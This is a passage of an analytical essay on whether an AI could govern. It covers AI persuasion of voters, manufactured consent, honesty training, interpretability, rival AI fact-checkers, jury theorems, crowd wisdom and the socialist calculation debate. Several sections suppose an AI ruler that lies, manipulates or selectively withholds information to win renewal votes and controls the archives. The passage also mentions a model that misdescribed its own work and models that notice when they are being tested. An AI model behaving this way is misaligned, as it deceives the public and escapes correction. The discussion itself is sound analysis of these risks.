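The experiments probably overstate what one conversation would do in ordinary life, where people can ignore a political chatbot or soon hear from the other side. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the effect of human campaigning on people's choice of candidate was zero. But an AI ruler could talk to every citizen every week, and the models of 2024 and 2025 were much weaker than today's.

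Even modest and temporary effects could decide a close vote. Suppose 45 percent of voters want to renew the AI's mandate, and its conversations win over a tenth of the rest. Support rises to 50.5 percent. If only two fifths of those won over still agree a month later, support drops to 47.2 percent. The AI would therefore win if it held the conversations in the week before the vote, but not if it held them a month earlier.

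### Approval that the ruler has produced

A vote to keep a ruler is evidence that the ruler is good only if voters would be less likely to keep a bad one. Suppose that an AI ruler is equally likely to be good or bad, and that voters renew good rulers 90 percent of the time and bad rulers 30 percent of the time. A renewal then raises the chance that the ruler is good from 50 to 75 percent. If lying and manipulation raise a bad ruler's chance of renewal to 85 percent, a renewal raises the chance that the ruler is good only to 51 percent. The ruler can still cite the votes, but they hardly distinguish good rulers from bad ones, so even a good ruler can no longer earn trust by winning them.

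Manipulation can also undermine a ruler's legitimacy. If people's consent gives a ruler the right to govern, a ruler that manufactures that consent is granting the right to itself. Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification for any political power does not count if the power itself produced that acceptance. He proposed asking whether they would give up the belief once they understood how they had come to hold it.

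Applied strictly, the principle would condemn every government, since they all run schools and explain their policies. Williams's question helps to separate explanation from manipulation. People who support a flood tax will probably go on supporting it if they learn that the government persuaded them with accurate maps, but they may not if they learn that it chose the evening when they were most tired and angry to make its case.

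A ruler can also influence what people say they want by choosing how to ask them. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) review methods of finding out what a population wants, from opinion polls to language models that summarise what people write in their own words. They argue that people's preferences depend partly on the setting in which they are asked, and that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure for finding it. They see AI summaries as a good way for people to discover where they agree, but warn against treating the summaries as binding or using them to justify political decisions afterwards. An AI ruler that ran its own consultations would write the questions, interpret the answers and then cite them as its mandate.

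Countries already have some defences against this. In Britain an independent commission reviews the wording of referendum questions, and civil servants avoid new announcements in the weeks before an election. A country with an AI ruler could also run an experiment that keeps a random sample of citizens out of reach of the ruler's messages for a few months. If they thought much less of the ruler than everyone else did, its approval would depend heavily on its messages. Parliament would then have reason to examine the messages closely, though they might not be manipulative, because accurate information can also change minds. The experiment would work only if the ruler respected it, which is a serious weakness if nobody can check.

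### Training for honesty and looking inside

One reply is that developers can train an AI not to lie. The range of results in Gray Swan's tests suggests that training can change an AI's behavior a great deal, and Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of ethical training carried over to new situations. But a low rate of cheating wouldn't be enough to show that an AI had become honest, since Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's environments and still misdescribed its own work.

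Even if the training worked perfectly and the AI never said anything false, it could still choose what to leave out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, distinguishes in its introduction between models like Crawford and Sobel's, in which people can say anything without direct penalty, and an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but not lie.

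That restriction can let a sceptical parliament get the whole truth from an AI that wants to hide part of it. Suppose the AI in the river example always wants more spending on defences. If the danger is very high, the AI will say so. Parliament can then infer from silence that the danger is not very high, so an AI that knows the danger is fairly high will also speak up, because silence would make parliament think the danger was lower and spend less. The same reasoning applies at each lower level of danger, until silence means that there is almost none.

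This works only if parliament knows that the AI has the figure. Parliament can draw a conclusion from the AI's silence about a known river, but not from its silence about a chemical that no human scientist has heard of. The further an AI's knowledge exceeds its people's, the more it can leave out without anyone noticing. Honesty training also does little to prevent manipulation through true statements, such as the carefully timed stories of public waste in the opening section.

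Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, might reveal what an AI leaves out. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 already use it to detect when a model is treating a situation as a test, whether or not the model mentions it. A similar tool that detected when a ruler's statements differed from its internal estimates would be a better lie detector than any available for human politicians. But reading a superintelligence's thoughts would be much harder, and AISI warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are already weakening. Citizens would also need to get the results from someone other than the ruler.

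### Rival AIs as fact-checkers

Capable AIs of their own could help people judge a persuasive ruler's claims. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements. Brazilian activists built something similar in 2016, a program called Rosie that looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions got better at telling true information from false, but only by about as much as those who used ordinary internet searches.

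In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended Crawford and Sobel's economic model to two experts. They found that a second opinion always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions, and never helps if both are biased the same way. A checker from a rival company or an opposition party would therefore be much more useful than a second copy of the ruler, even if the checker had its own agenda.

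The checkers would need to be capable enough to follow what the ruler was doing. They would be best at checking plain factual claims, which are often easier to check than to produce, and worst at catching a ruler that misleads by choosing which true claims to report. Page adds the political condition that each AI must serve its own user and AI companies must have little central influence over what the AIs say.

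If the condition fails, the same technology serves the ruler. Page recalls that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. An AI state could assign an agent to each person. A personal assistant that hears a user's doubts about the government can help the user investigate them, or it can report them and suggest which argument would dispel them. The user might not be able to tell which it was doing.

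### The record of human politicians

Human rulers also lie, and some evidence suggests that elections reward them for it. *Eliciting Preferences for Truth-Telling in a Survey of Politicians* (Katharina Janezic and Aina Gallego, 2020) describes a survey of 816 Spanish mayors that included a small test of honesty. The mayors flipped a coin in private, and those who reported heads received a detailed report on the results. Far more than half, the share expected by chance, reported heads. The survey could not identify individual liars, but mayors who reported heads were more likely to win re-election.

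A supporter of handover could use this to argue that an AI which never faces an election has less reason to deceive anybody. That is true, and it is a problem for the safer proposals, because a President Claude that voters could remove would have a motive to mislead them. But if a permanent ruler did lie, nobody would be able to correct it.

Human lies also tend to come out, because other people know the truth. In December 1956 the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that he had not known Israel would attack Egypt. In fact his government had agreed the attack with France and Israel two months earlier, in a secret document signed at Sèvres. Eden had the British copies destroyed, but an Israeli copy survived. An AI that ran a government's archives as well as its policy might not leave anyone else with a copy.

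## How votes and discussion pool what people know

Landemore rejects rule by the wise, arguing that ordinary people who decide together can do better than experts. This depends on aggregation, meaning any procedure that combines many people's judgements or choices into one result, such as a vote, an average or a price. Votes, averages and discussions can all pool knowledge, but they can also spread mistakes.

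### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its individual members. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, that this chance is above 50 percent, and that votes are independent, so knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100 percent as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties).

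Suppose each voter is right 55 percent of the time. In a group of three, the chance that all are right is 0.55³, or 16.6 percent, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8 percent. The majority is therefore right 57.5 percent of the time, hardly better than one voter. In a larger group, the share of correct votes stays closer to 55 percent, so it seldom falls below half.

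| Voters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last column shows the same arithmetic for voters who are each slightly worse than a coin toss. A thousand of them will almost always choose wrongly.

Adding voters can also make a group's decisions worse if the newcomers know less. If an engineer who is right 80 percent of the time shares a decision with two people who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority of the three is right only 70 percent of the time. Without her, it would take about 70 such people to match her accuracy. If everyone's accuracy were known, the best rule would weight each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, which would give her nearly seven times the weight of each of the others.

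Voters' accuracy is rarely known, so this is a weaker argument for epistocracy than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, may mislead. Estlund accepts that some citizens are more competent than others, but rejects epistocracy because nobody can identify the more competent ones beyond reasonable doubt.

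The theorem also requires a question that has a correct answer before the vote, such as whether a dam will hold. There may be no correct answer to whether a town should prefer a dam to a hospital. With three or more options, there may not even be a stable majority, which is the difficulty behind Arrow's theorem.

### Correlated errors

Even with a secret ballot, votes may not be independent. Voters who never speak to each other may still read the same newspapers and trust the same official figures, so when a shared source is wrong, many of them make the same mistake. These mistakes are called correlated errors, and adding more voters who make them does not cancel them out.

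A hypothetical town is voting on whether its flood wall is strong enough. Everyone relies on one engineering survey, which is sound 80 percent of the time and misleading otherwise. Each voter is right 70 percent of the time when the survey is sound and 30 percent of the time when it is misleading, or 62 percent overall. Because the voters share the survey, the majority in a large vote will almost always be right when the survey is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. The town will therefore be right about 80 percent of the time, whether a thousand people vote or a million. If the votes were independent, a majority of 1,001 voters who were each right 62 percent of the time would practically never be wrong.

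Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this in 2013. They assume that votes are independent given the evidence voters share, and that evidence raising voters' accuracy a given amount above 50 percent is at least as common as evidence lowering it the same amount below. Larger groups are then more reliable, but only up to a limit set by how often the evidence points to the right answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a more believable account of large groups than Condorcet's because it does not make them infallible.

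A simple formula measures how much correlated errors cost. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, their errors each have variance σ² and average zero, and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

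m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, it never exceeds 10.

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | just under 100 | just under 10 | 3.3 |

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes. In the flood example, the correlation between one voter being right and another being right is about 0.11, so by the formula the whole town is equivalent to about nine independent voters. If nine independent voters were each right 62 percent of the time, their majority would be right 77 percent of the time, close to the town's 80 percent.

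Once a group is fairly large, it gains more from new sources of information than from new members. If other engineers carried out two more independent surveys, each as reliable as the first, and each third of the town relied on a different survey, the majority would be right about 90 percent of the time.

### The average of many guesses

In 1906, visitors to a livestock fair in Plymouth guessed how much an ox would weigh once a butcher had dressed it. The scientist Francis Galton collected 787 of the guesses. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

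The social scientist Scott Page, in his book *The Difference* (2007), explains such results with an identity that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

To prove it, let θ be the true value, *s* one person's guess and *c* the average of all the guesses. Each person's error has two parts:

s − θ = (s − c) + (c − θ)

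Squaring this gives (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)². Now take the average over everyone. The middle term disappears, because the distances of the guesses from their own average add up to zero. What remains is:

average of (s − θ)² = average of (s − c)² + (c − θ)²

Moving the variance to the other side gives Page's identity, which implies that the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error, and is smaller whenever they disagree.

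Suppose three councillors guess the cost of a bridge that will in fact cost 100 million.

| Guesses | Average guess | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 100, 160 | 110 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 70, 100, 220 | 130 | 5,100 | 4,200 | 900 |
| 140, 150, 160 | 150 | 2,567 | 67 | 2,500 |

In the top row the crowd misses by only 10, although two of its members miss by 30 and 60. The councillor who guessed 100 does better than the crowd, which is consistent with the identity because it compares the crowd with its average member, not its best one.

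More variety can make a crowd less accurate, although people often take the identity to show that a crowd should be as varied as possible. The guesses in the middle row are more varied than those in the top row, but the crowd does worse because the wild guess of 220 adds more to the individual errors than to the variance. If every member is accurate, the crowd is accurate too, but a very varied crowd can still be badly wrong. The bottom row shows a shared error, which averaging barely reduces.

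The identity holds for any set of numbers, so it cannot show that crowds are wise, but it does show why it matters whether people's errors lie on both sides of the truth.

### "Diversity trumps ability"

Votes and averages combine judgements that people have already made, but a discussion can also produce an answer that nobody had at the start. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled this kind of teamwork. (Page is again Scott Page, and Lu Hong is his co-author.)

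Their model has a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a single best solution worth 1. A problem solver is a rule that takes any starting solution and returns another one. A group works by passing a solution round until no member can change it. Hong and Page assume the following:

- A solver never returns anything worse than it started with, and gains nothing by trying again from where it stopped.
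- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on.
- One solver has a higher average result than every other.

Solvers are drawn from the pool at random, with repeats allowed and every solver having some chance of selection. By the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers *N*₁ and *N*, with *N* larger than *N*₁, such that a group of *N*₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than a group of the *N*₁ individually best solvers from a separate random draw of *N*.

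An example from Romaniega (2023), *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, has four solutions: plans A, B, C and D, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Ann can improve A to B and C to D. Ben can only improve B to C, and Carla can only improve A to B. If each plan is equally likely as a starting point, Ann averages 3/4, and Ben and Carla each average 11/16. Ann is the best solver, but if she starts from A she gets stuck at B, and so would a hundred copies of her. Ann and Ben together always reach D, because each can continue where the other stops.

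Romaniega writes that a group without Ann cannot outperform her. This is wrong by the theorem's measure, because Ben and Carla together average 13/16, which beats Ann's average. So two weaker solvers with complementary skills can beat a stronger one, and this part of Hong and Page's idea is sound.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. With steps of up to 20, there were 6,840 possible solvers. Working as a group, the ten best solvers reached an average value of 93.5, while a group of ten random solvers reached 96.1. Hong and Page argue that the best solvers resembled one another and so got stuck in the same places.

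### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected.

The claim is false because its assumptions allow ties. If two solutions are equally good, one solver may move the group from the first to the second while another moves it back, and the group never improves. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this.

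Thompson uses a die to show why the corrected theorem is trivial. Each face stands for one of six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the 50 best results will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the best solver. The theorem's assumptions already guarantee that all six together find the best solution and that the best solver sometimes fails, even when joined by 49 copies of itself. The "diverse" group wins because it contains every solver, including the best one.

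Hong and Page introduced their result with a company that has tested 1,000 applicants and must choose between the 20 highest scorers and 20 people picked at random. The theorem does not settle that choice, because the 20 highest scorers would have partly different skills, and 20 random applicants might lack a skill that the job needs. Hong and Page say that the top solvers are identical only in the simple version of their model, and merely similar in a more general version. A theorem cannot show how similar the best applicants for a real job are.

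Thompson reproduced the simulation but doubted that diversity explained the result. Groups she built to score as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributes the result to randomness, which computer scientists have long known to improve some algorithms.

Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that Thompson's mathematical objections are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, although he thinks her point about randomness is valuable. His reply is too dismissive, since her example with ties does refute the theorem as originally stated. Daniel Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* makes a better case on the simulation. He defends diversity as the explanation and asks for more care in measuring it. Hong and Page's measure compares two lists position by position,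 so it counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, even though they contain the same three steps. A group can therefore get the top score even if its members have few distinct steps among them, which weakens Thompson's test.

In one run of the simulation that Hong and Page report in detail, with steps of up to 12, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Results from solvers this close in ability are not evidence that diversity makes up for a large difference in ability. The values on the circle are also random, so a solver that does well on one circle has mostly been lucky. In simulations where good solutions lie close to other good ones, the best performers tend to win, unless the pool of possible solvers is much larger.

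In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski replicated Hong and Page's models. Their conclusion seems the fairest verdict on the dispute: diversity may sometimes beat ability, but these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

### Landemore's argument for democracy

Landemore (2012) built the best-known political argument on the theorem in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*. In her account, a democracy first discusses a problem and then votes on the proposed solutions. She treats discussion as problem-solving, which depends most on participants seeing the problem in different ways, or what she calls cognitive diversity. Including more people increases this diversity, so inclusive decisions should generally be better. In the vote, Page's identity applies, and variety matters as much as ability.

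Landemore (2013) illustrates how discussion pools what people know with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror doubts that a defendant is guilty. He cannot prove his case alone, but as the jurors go over the evidence, each notices something the others had missed, and they acquit the defendant. When a group has to be small, Landemore argues for choosing its members by lot. She describes the argument as purely a priori, about an ideal type of deliberation.

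She has called it counterintuitive that a random group of people who think differently should outdo "a bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega objects that this result is one of the model's assumptions, because the model treats any number of Einsteins as equivalent to one. By letting members disagree and allowing the diverse group a small loss of ability, he proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity. He uses it to show that the choice of assumptions decides which group wins, and does not claim that it describes society either.

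Hong and Page's model assumes that every solver ranks the solutions in the same way, so nobody ever objects to an improvement. Politics fits this assumption especially badly, because a change that one party in a parliament considers an improvement may be what another party was elected to prevent. However, Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics have been wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

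Landemore also argues, without relying on the theorem, that nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the next few decades, so nobody can choose in advance the experts with the right skills. She sees a broad assembly as insurance against this uncertainty. The argument is plausible, but it supports including many kinds of people more clearly than it supports including everybody, and an epistocrat could answer it by appointing a varied council.

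### What happens when people talk

When people discuss a question and share what they know, each of them has more information, but their judgments also become more alike, so their remaining errors are more likely to coincide.

Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers can harm a group's judgment in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They paid 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, for accurate estimates of quantities such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw the other students' estimates, some saw only the average, and some saw neither. The estimates of students who saw either moved closer together, but their groups' collective estimates did not become more accurate. These students also grew more confident even as the truth moved toward the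 edge of their range of answers or outside it, so a minister who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

Page's identity implies that if the average guess stays the same and the variance falls, the average individual error falls by the same amount. Copying can therefore help the individuals who do it, even though someone who pools their answers gains nothing.

*Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, found a much larger benefit from discussion. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the answers people had given alone. Even the average of four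 groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average of thousands of people who had answered alone.

The two experiments are compatible. The Zurich students saw only numbers, so they could not tell whether a number came from someone who knew the length of the border or someone who was guessing. In Buenos Aires, people could give reasons and drop an answer that nobody could defend. The groups were also separate, so a persuasive mistake at one table did not spread to the others. But people in Buenos Aires had no stake in questions like the height of the Eiffel Tower, so a debate about taxes may go differently.

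People in discussion also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Suppose four councillors have to choose between two builders. All four know the same two good things about the first builder, and each knows a different good thing about the second. Each councillor arrives preferring the first builder, by two points to one, although together they know enough to prefer the second, by four points to two. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 25 years of experiments on hidden profiles and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. The councillors would have done better to begin by asking each person what only they knew.

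### Caplan's evidence against voters

Defenders of democracy sometimes argue that ignorant voters do little harm because their mistakes cancel out. If 90 percent of voters know nothing and split evenly, and the other 10 percent know the right answer, the right side wins with 55 percent of the vote. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation. It can fail if the ignorant voters lean the wrong way. If they split 60 to 40 for the wrong side, the right side gets only 46 percent.

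The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters make systematic errors about economics. His main evidence is a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates the same questions. The public was much more likely to blame the country's economic problems on foreign aid, immigration and companies sending jobs abroad, and was much more pessimistic about the economy's long-run prospects. Hardly any economists thought foreign aid was a major problem, and it is only about 1 percent of the federal budget. Caplan sorts the public's errors into four biases: against markets, against foreigners, in favour of preserving jobs for their own sake, and towards pessimism.

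Most of the gap between economists' views and the public's remained after Caplan adjusted for income, job security, party and ideology, among other things. He adjusted for these because economists are richer than most people and have safer jobs, which might explain why they like free trade. Caplan attributes the remaining gap to incentives. Someone who holds a false belief about cars may buy a bad one. But a voter loses almost nothing by voting on a false belief about tariffs, because one vote almost never decides an election, so people are free to believe whatever they find most comfortable.

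Landemore concedes that majority rule makes shared prejudices worse. If citizens hold the same wrong views, the majority may do worse than a single citizen picked at random. She doubts that this happens often in a free society that encourages dissent, because people would have to be both badly mistaken on average and alike in their thinking. But disagreement helps only if enough people err in each direction for their mistakes to cancel out. The Americans in Caplan's survey lived in the kind of society she describes and disagreed with one another about trade and immigration, yet their average answer was still far from the economists'.

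But the survey does not prove that the economists were right. They had read many of the same textbooks, so 250 of them may amount to far fewer independent judges. Later research on trade also moved somewhat towards the public's view. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that competition from Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Most economists still think trade makes countries richer overall, but many had underestimated how long the harm to particular towns would last. Caplan's evidence is strongest on simple facts, such as the size of the foreign aid budget, and weaker where economists rely on a theory they all share.

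### When the many are wise

A large group is likely to be right if most of its members have some evidence of their own and their mistakes have different causes. Discussion improves the group's answer if people can check one another's reasons, but it can make the answer worse if they only hear one another's conclusions.

Much therefore depends on the question. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research which found that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems. This makes sense because high and low guesses can cancel out, but faulty proofs can't be averaged into a correct one. *The more the merrier?* (2018) adds that large groups may not be the best choice for complex problems where a right answer is hard to demonstrate. If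 one member solves a crossword clue, the others can see that the answer fits, but a member who has correctly worked out the long-run effect of a pension reform may not be able to convince anybody.

In a decision about a flood wall, residents who each remember how high the water came in their own street can together produce a good map of past floods, because they misremember in different ways. A few engineers, preferably from different firms, can better judge whether a new type of concrete will last 50 years, since most residents would be guessing or repeating the same newspaper article. The residents can settle by vote whether the wall is worth the extra tax, but the jury theorem gives no assurance that the result is right unless they agree on what would make it right.

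## What a central ruler cannot easily find out

Each resident in the flood-wall example knows how high the water came in their own street. Knowledge of this kind is dispersed, meaning that many people hold parts of it and nobody holds it all. A central ruler has to collect it before using it. Economists have argued for a century about whether that is possible, mostly while debating whether a socialist state could run an economy without markets.

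Most of Alexander's proposals would leave markets alone, so an AI ruler might never have to plan a whole economy. But governments also decide about bridges, schools and flood defences, which people don't buy individually, and a ruler would face many of the same difficulties there.

### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the dispute with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He assumed that the planners meant well and already knew which goods people wanted. They would still have to decide how to produce those goods. A railway can go through a hill, which takes more labour and steel, or around it, which takes more land. A private builder compares the costs in money, and those costs reflect what other people would pay for the same steel and land. If the state owns all the steel and land, nobody trades them and they have no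 prices, so planners choosing between the routes would be "groping in the dark".

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners need prices but can do without markets in steel and land. In his scheme, which Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) describe in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, a planning board announces a price for every input. Managers have to take these prices as given, choose the cheapest way to produce, and expand until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The board raises the price of steel if managers ask for more than there is, and lowers it if steel piles up. After enough rounds, supply should match demand. By 1967 Lange thought a computer could do the adjusting, and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

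Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that central planners assume somebody already has the data. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to leave half empty, and it changes daily. A central board would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, even when those differences should determine the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

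That person's decisions still have to fit with everyone else's, and Hayek thought prices make this possible. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes. The makers of the substitutes adjust in turn, and hardly any of these businesses need to know that the mine closed.

Economists disagree about who won the debate. According to Cottrell and Cockshott, the standard post-war view was that Lange won, but later historians argue that he solved the problem only for an economy that does not change. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, consider the question open because what planners can find out depends on technology. Martinelli (2024) stresses the limits of planning in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, but thinks that neither Mises nor Hayek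 clearly showed that planning is impossible in principle.

Part of the confusion comes from treating three obstacles as one. There may be too much to compute, the facts may be unrecorded or impossible to put into words, and people may have a reason to misreport what they know. More intelligence helps much more with some of these than with others.

### Too much to compute

Suppose a tonne of steel takes 4 hours of labour and a tonne of coal, while a tonne of coal takes 1 hour of labour and 0.2 tonnes of steel. The full labour cost of each depends on the other:

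steel = 4 + coal

coal = 1 + 0.2 × steel

The solution is 6.25 hours of labour for steel and 2.25 for coal. Cottrell and Cockshott, who want planners to measure costs in labour time, asked how long a supercomputer from the mid-1980s would take to do the same calculation for 10 million products, roughly the number in the Soviet economy.

| Method | Calculations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Solve all the equations exactly | 10²¹ | 1.5 million years |
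| Approximate the answer in 20 rounds | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 years |
| Approximate, using only the 100 or so inputs each product needs | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 17 minutes |

Computers are now far faster, so a superintelligence could easily calculate the costs of a known set of production methods. Choosing among rival methods is a larger problem, but a lack of computing power is no longer a good reason to think planning impossible.

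With 10 million products and 100 inputs each, the planners would still have to collect a billion figures and keep them up to date. The first Soviet table of this kind, in 1960, covered 157 products. Cottrell and Cockshott leave data gathering out of their calculation, though they argue elsewhere that cheap networked computers in every enterprise could handle it. Cockshott (1996) also argues, in *Hayek and planning*, that a planned economy would need to transmit less information than a market does. He may be right about the quantity, but Hayek was worried about knowledge that never gets put into a form anyone could transmit.

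The same gap appears in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), which compared a computer planner with a market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. On a combined measure of failures such as unmet demand and inequality, where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31. However, the planner started with the full table of what each industry needs from the others, which is a fair example of what Hayek complained about in 1945 when he wrote that economists "assume the problem away". The market's firms did not use the table, and in a representative economy about 41 percent of sectors had no firms. Fernández Salguero himself says the result does not show that planning is superior.

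### Facts nobody has put into words

Some local facts are hard for a central ruler to find out only because nobody has recorded them. A farmer knows that one corner of a field drains badly, but a moisture sensor or a satellite could detect this too. AI should help a great deal here, since it can easily read and combine records that no ministry would have the staff to study.

Tacit knowledge is harder to collect. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described it by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who meets a local business owner about extending a loan and senses that something is wrong. She could not list the cues in his posture and speech behind this impression, so she could not report them to a central planner.

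But an AI may not need her to. Polanyi also thought that studying the theory of the motor car could not replace a driver's skill. He was right about theory, but self-driving cars learned largely from examples. An AI could likewise learn from recordings of a million loan meetings and from which loans people repaid. The Cosmos Institute replies that somebody has to decide what to record, and may leave out something that mattered, such as a handshake. It also argues that driving is a narrow physical task, while judging a borrower means interpreting another person's intentions. Only evidence can settle whether that difference will last, and the evidence should include the bank manager's own record of judging borrowers. Her advantage is likely to be largest in rare situations, where an AI has few past examples to learn from.

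Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model what happens inside a company once local knowledge can move. If only the local manager can hold it, the company does best when managers own their branches, because they then have more reason to learn about local tastes. If headquarters can acquire the knowledge, central ownership is sure to do better when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

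Here *N* is the number of branches, and *K* is the number headquarters can keep track of. Central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could produce without headquarters. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 2.4 if headquarters can follow only 50 of them, but by only 1.2 if AI lets it follow all 100.

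Central control of small decisions is older than modern AI. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. But the economist Avi Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. A franchise's headquarters holds much of the tacit skill in marketing and supply, and a café owner who could get that skill from an AI might not need the franchise. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm supports broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

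That doubt is reasonable because a cookie chain buys its flour at market prices and loses customers to other bakers if its central plan is bad, while a planner for the whole economy would have neither market prices nor rivals. In a reply reproduced by Property and Freedom Society (2026), the economist Saifedean Ammous draws on Mises to argue that the real problem is the lack of owners who gain or lose by their decisions, which no amount of knowledge would solve. His objection is serious for an AI that took over all property, but it mostly doesn't apply to one that governed a market economy.

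### People with a reason to misreport

Suppose an AI ruler is considering a bridge that would serve three towns. It would cost 90, and each town would pay 30. The ruler asks each town what the bridge is worth to it and will build it if the reported values add up to more than the cost.

| Town | True value | Share of cost | Gain if built |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Second | 25 | 30 | −5 |
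| Third | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Total | 85 | 90 | −5 |

The bridge is worth less than it costs, so the ruler should not build it. But if the first town reports 60 and the others are honest, the reported values total 95 and the ruler builds it. The first town gains 20 by exaggerating, at the expense of the other two.

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a tax that removes the temptation. Any town whose report changes the decision pays the net loss that the change causes the other towns. Here the other two towns would lose 5 and 20, so the first town would pay 25 for a gain of 20 and does better by telling the truth.

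This works whatever the first town's true value is. If the value is *v*, getting the bridge brings the town *v* − 30 − 25, which is positive only when *v* is above 55. The other towns' values add up to 35, so the total also passes 90 only when *v* is above 55, which means the town wants the bridge only when it is worth building.

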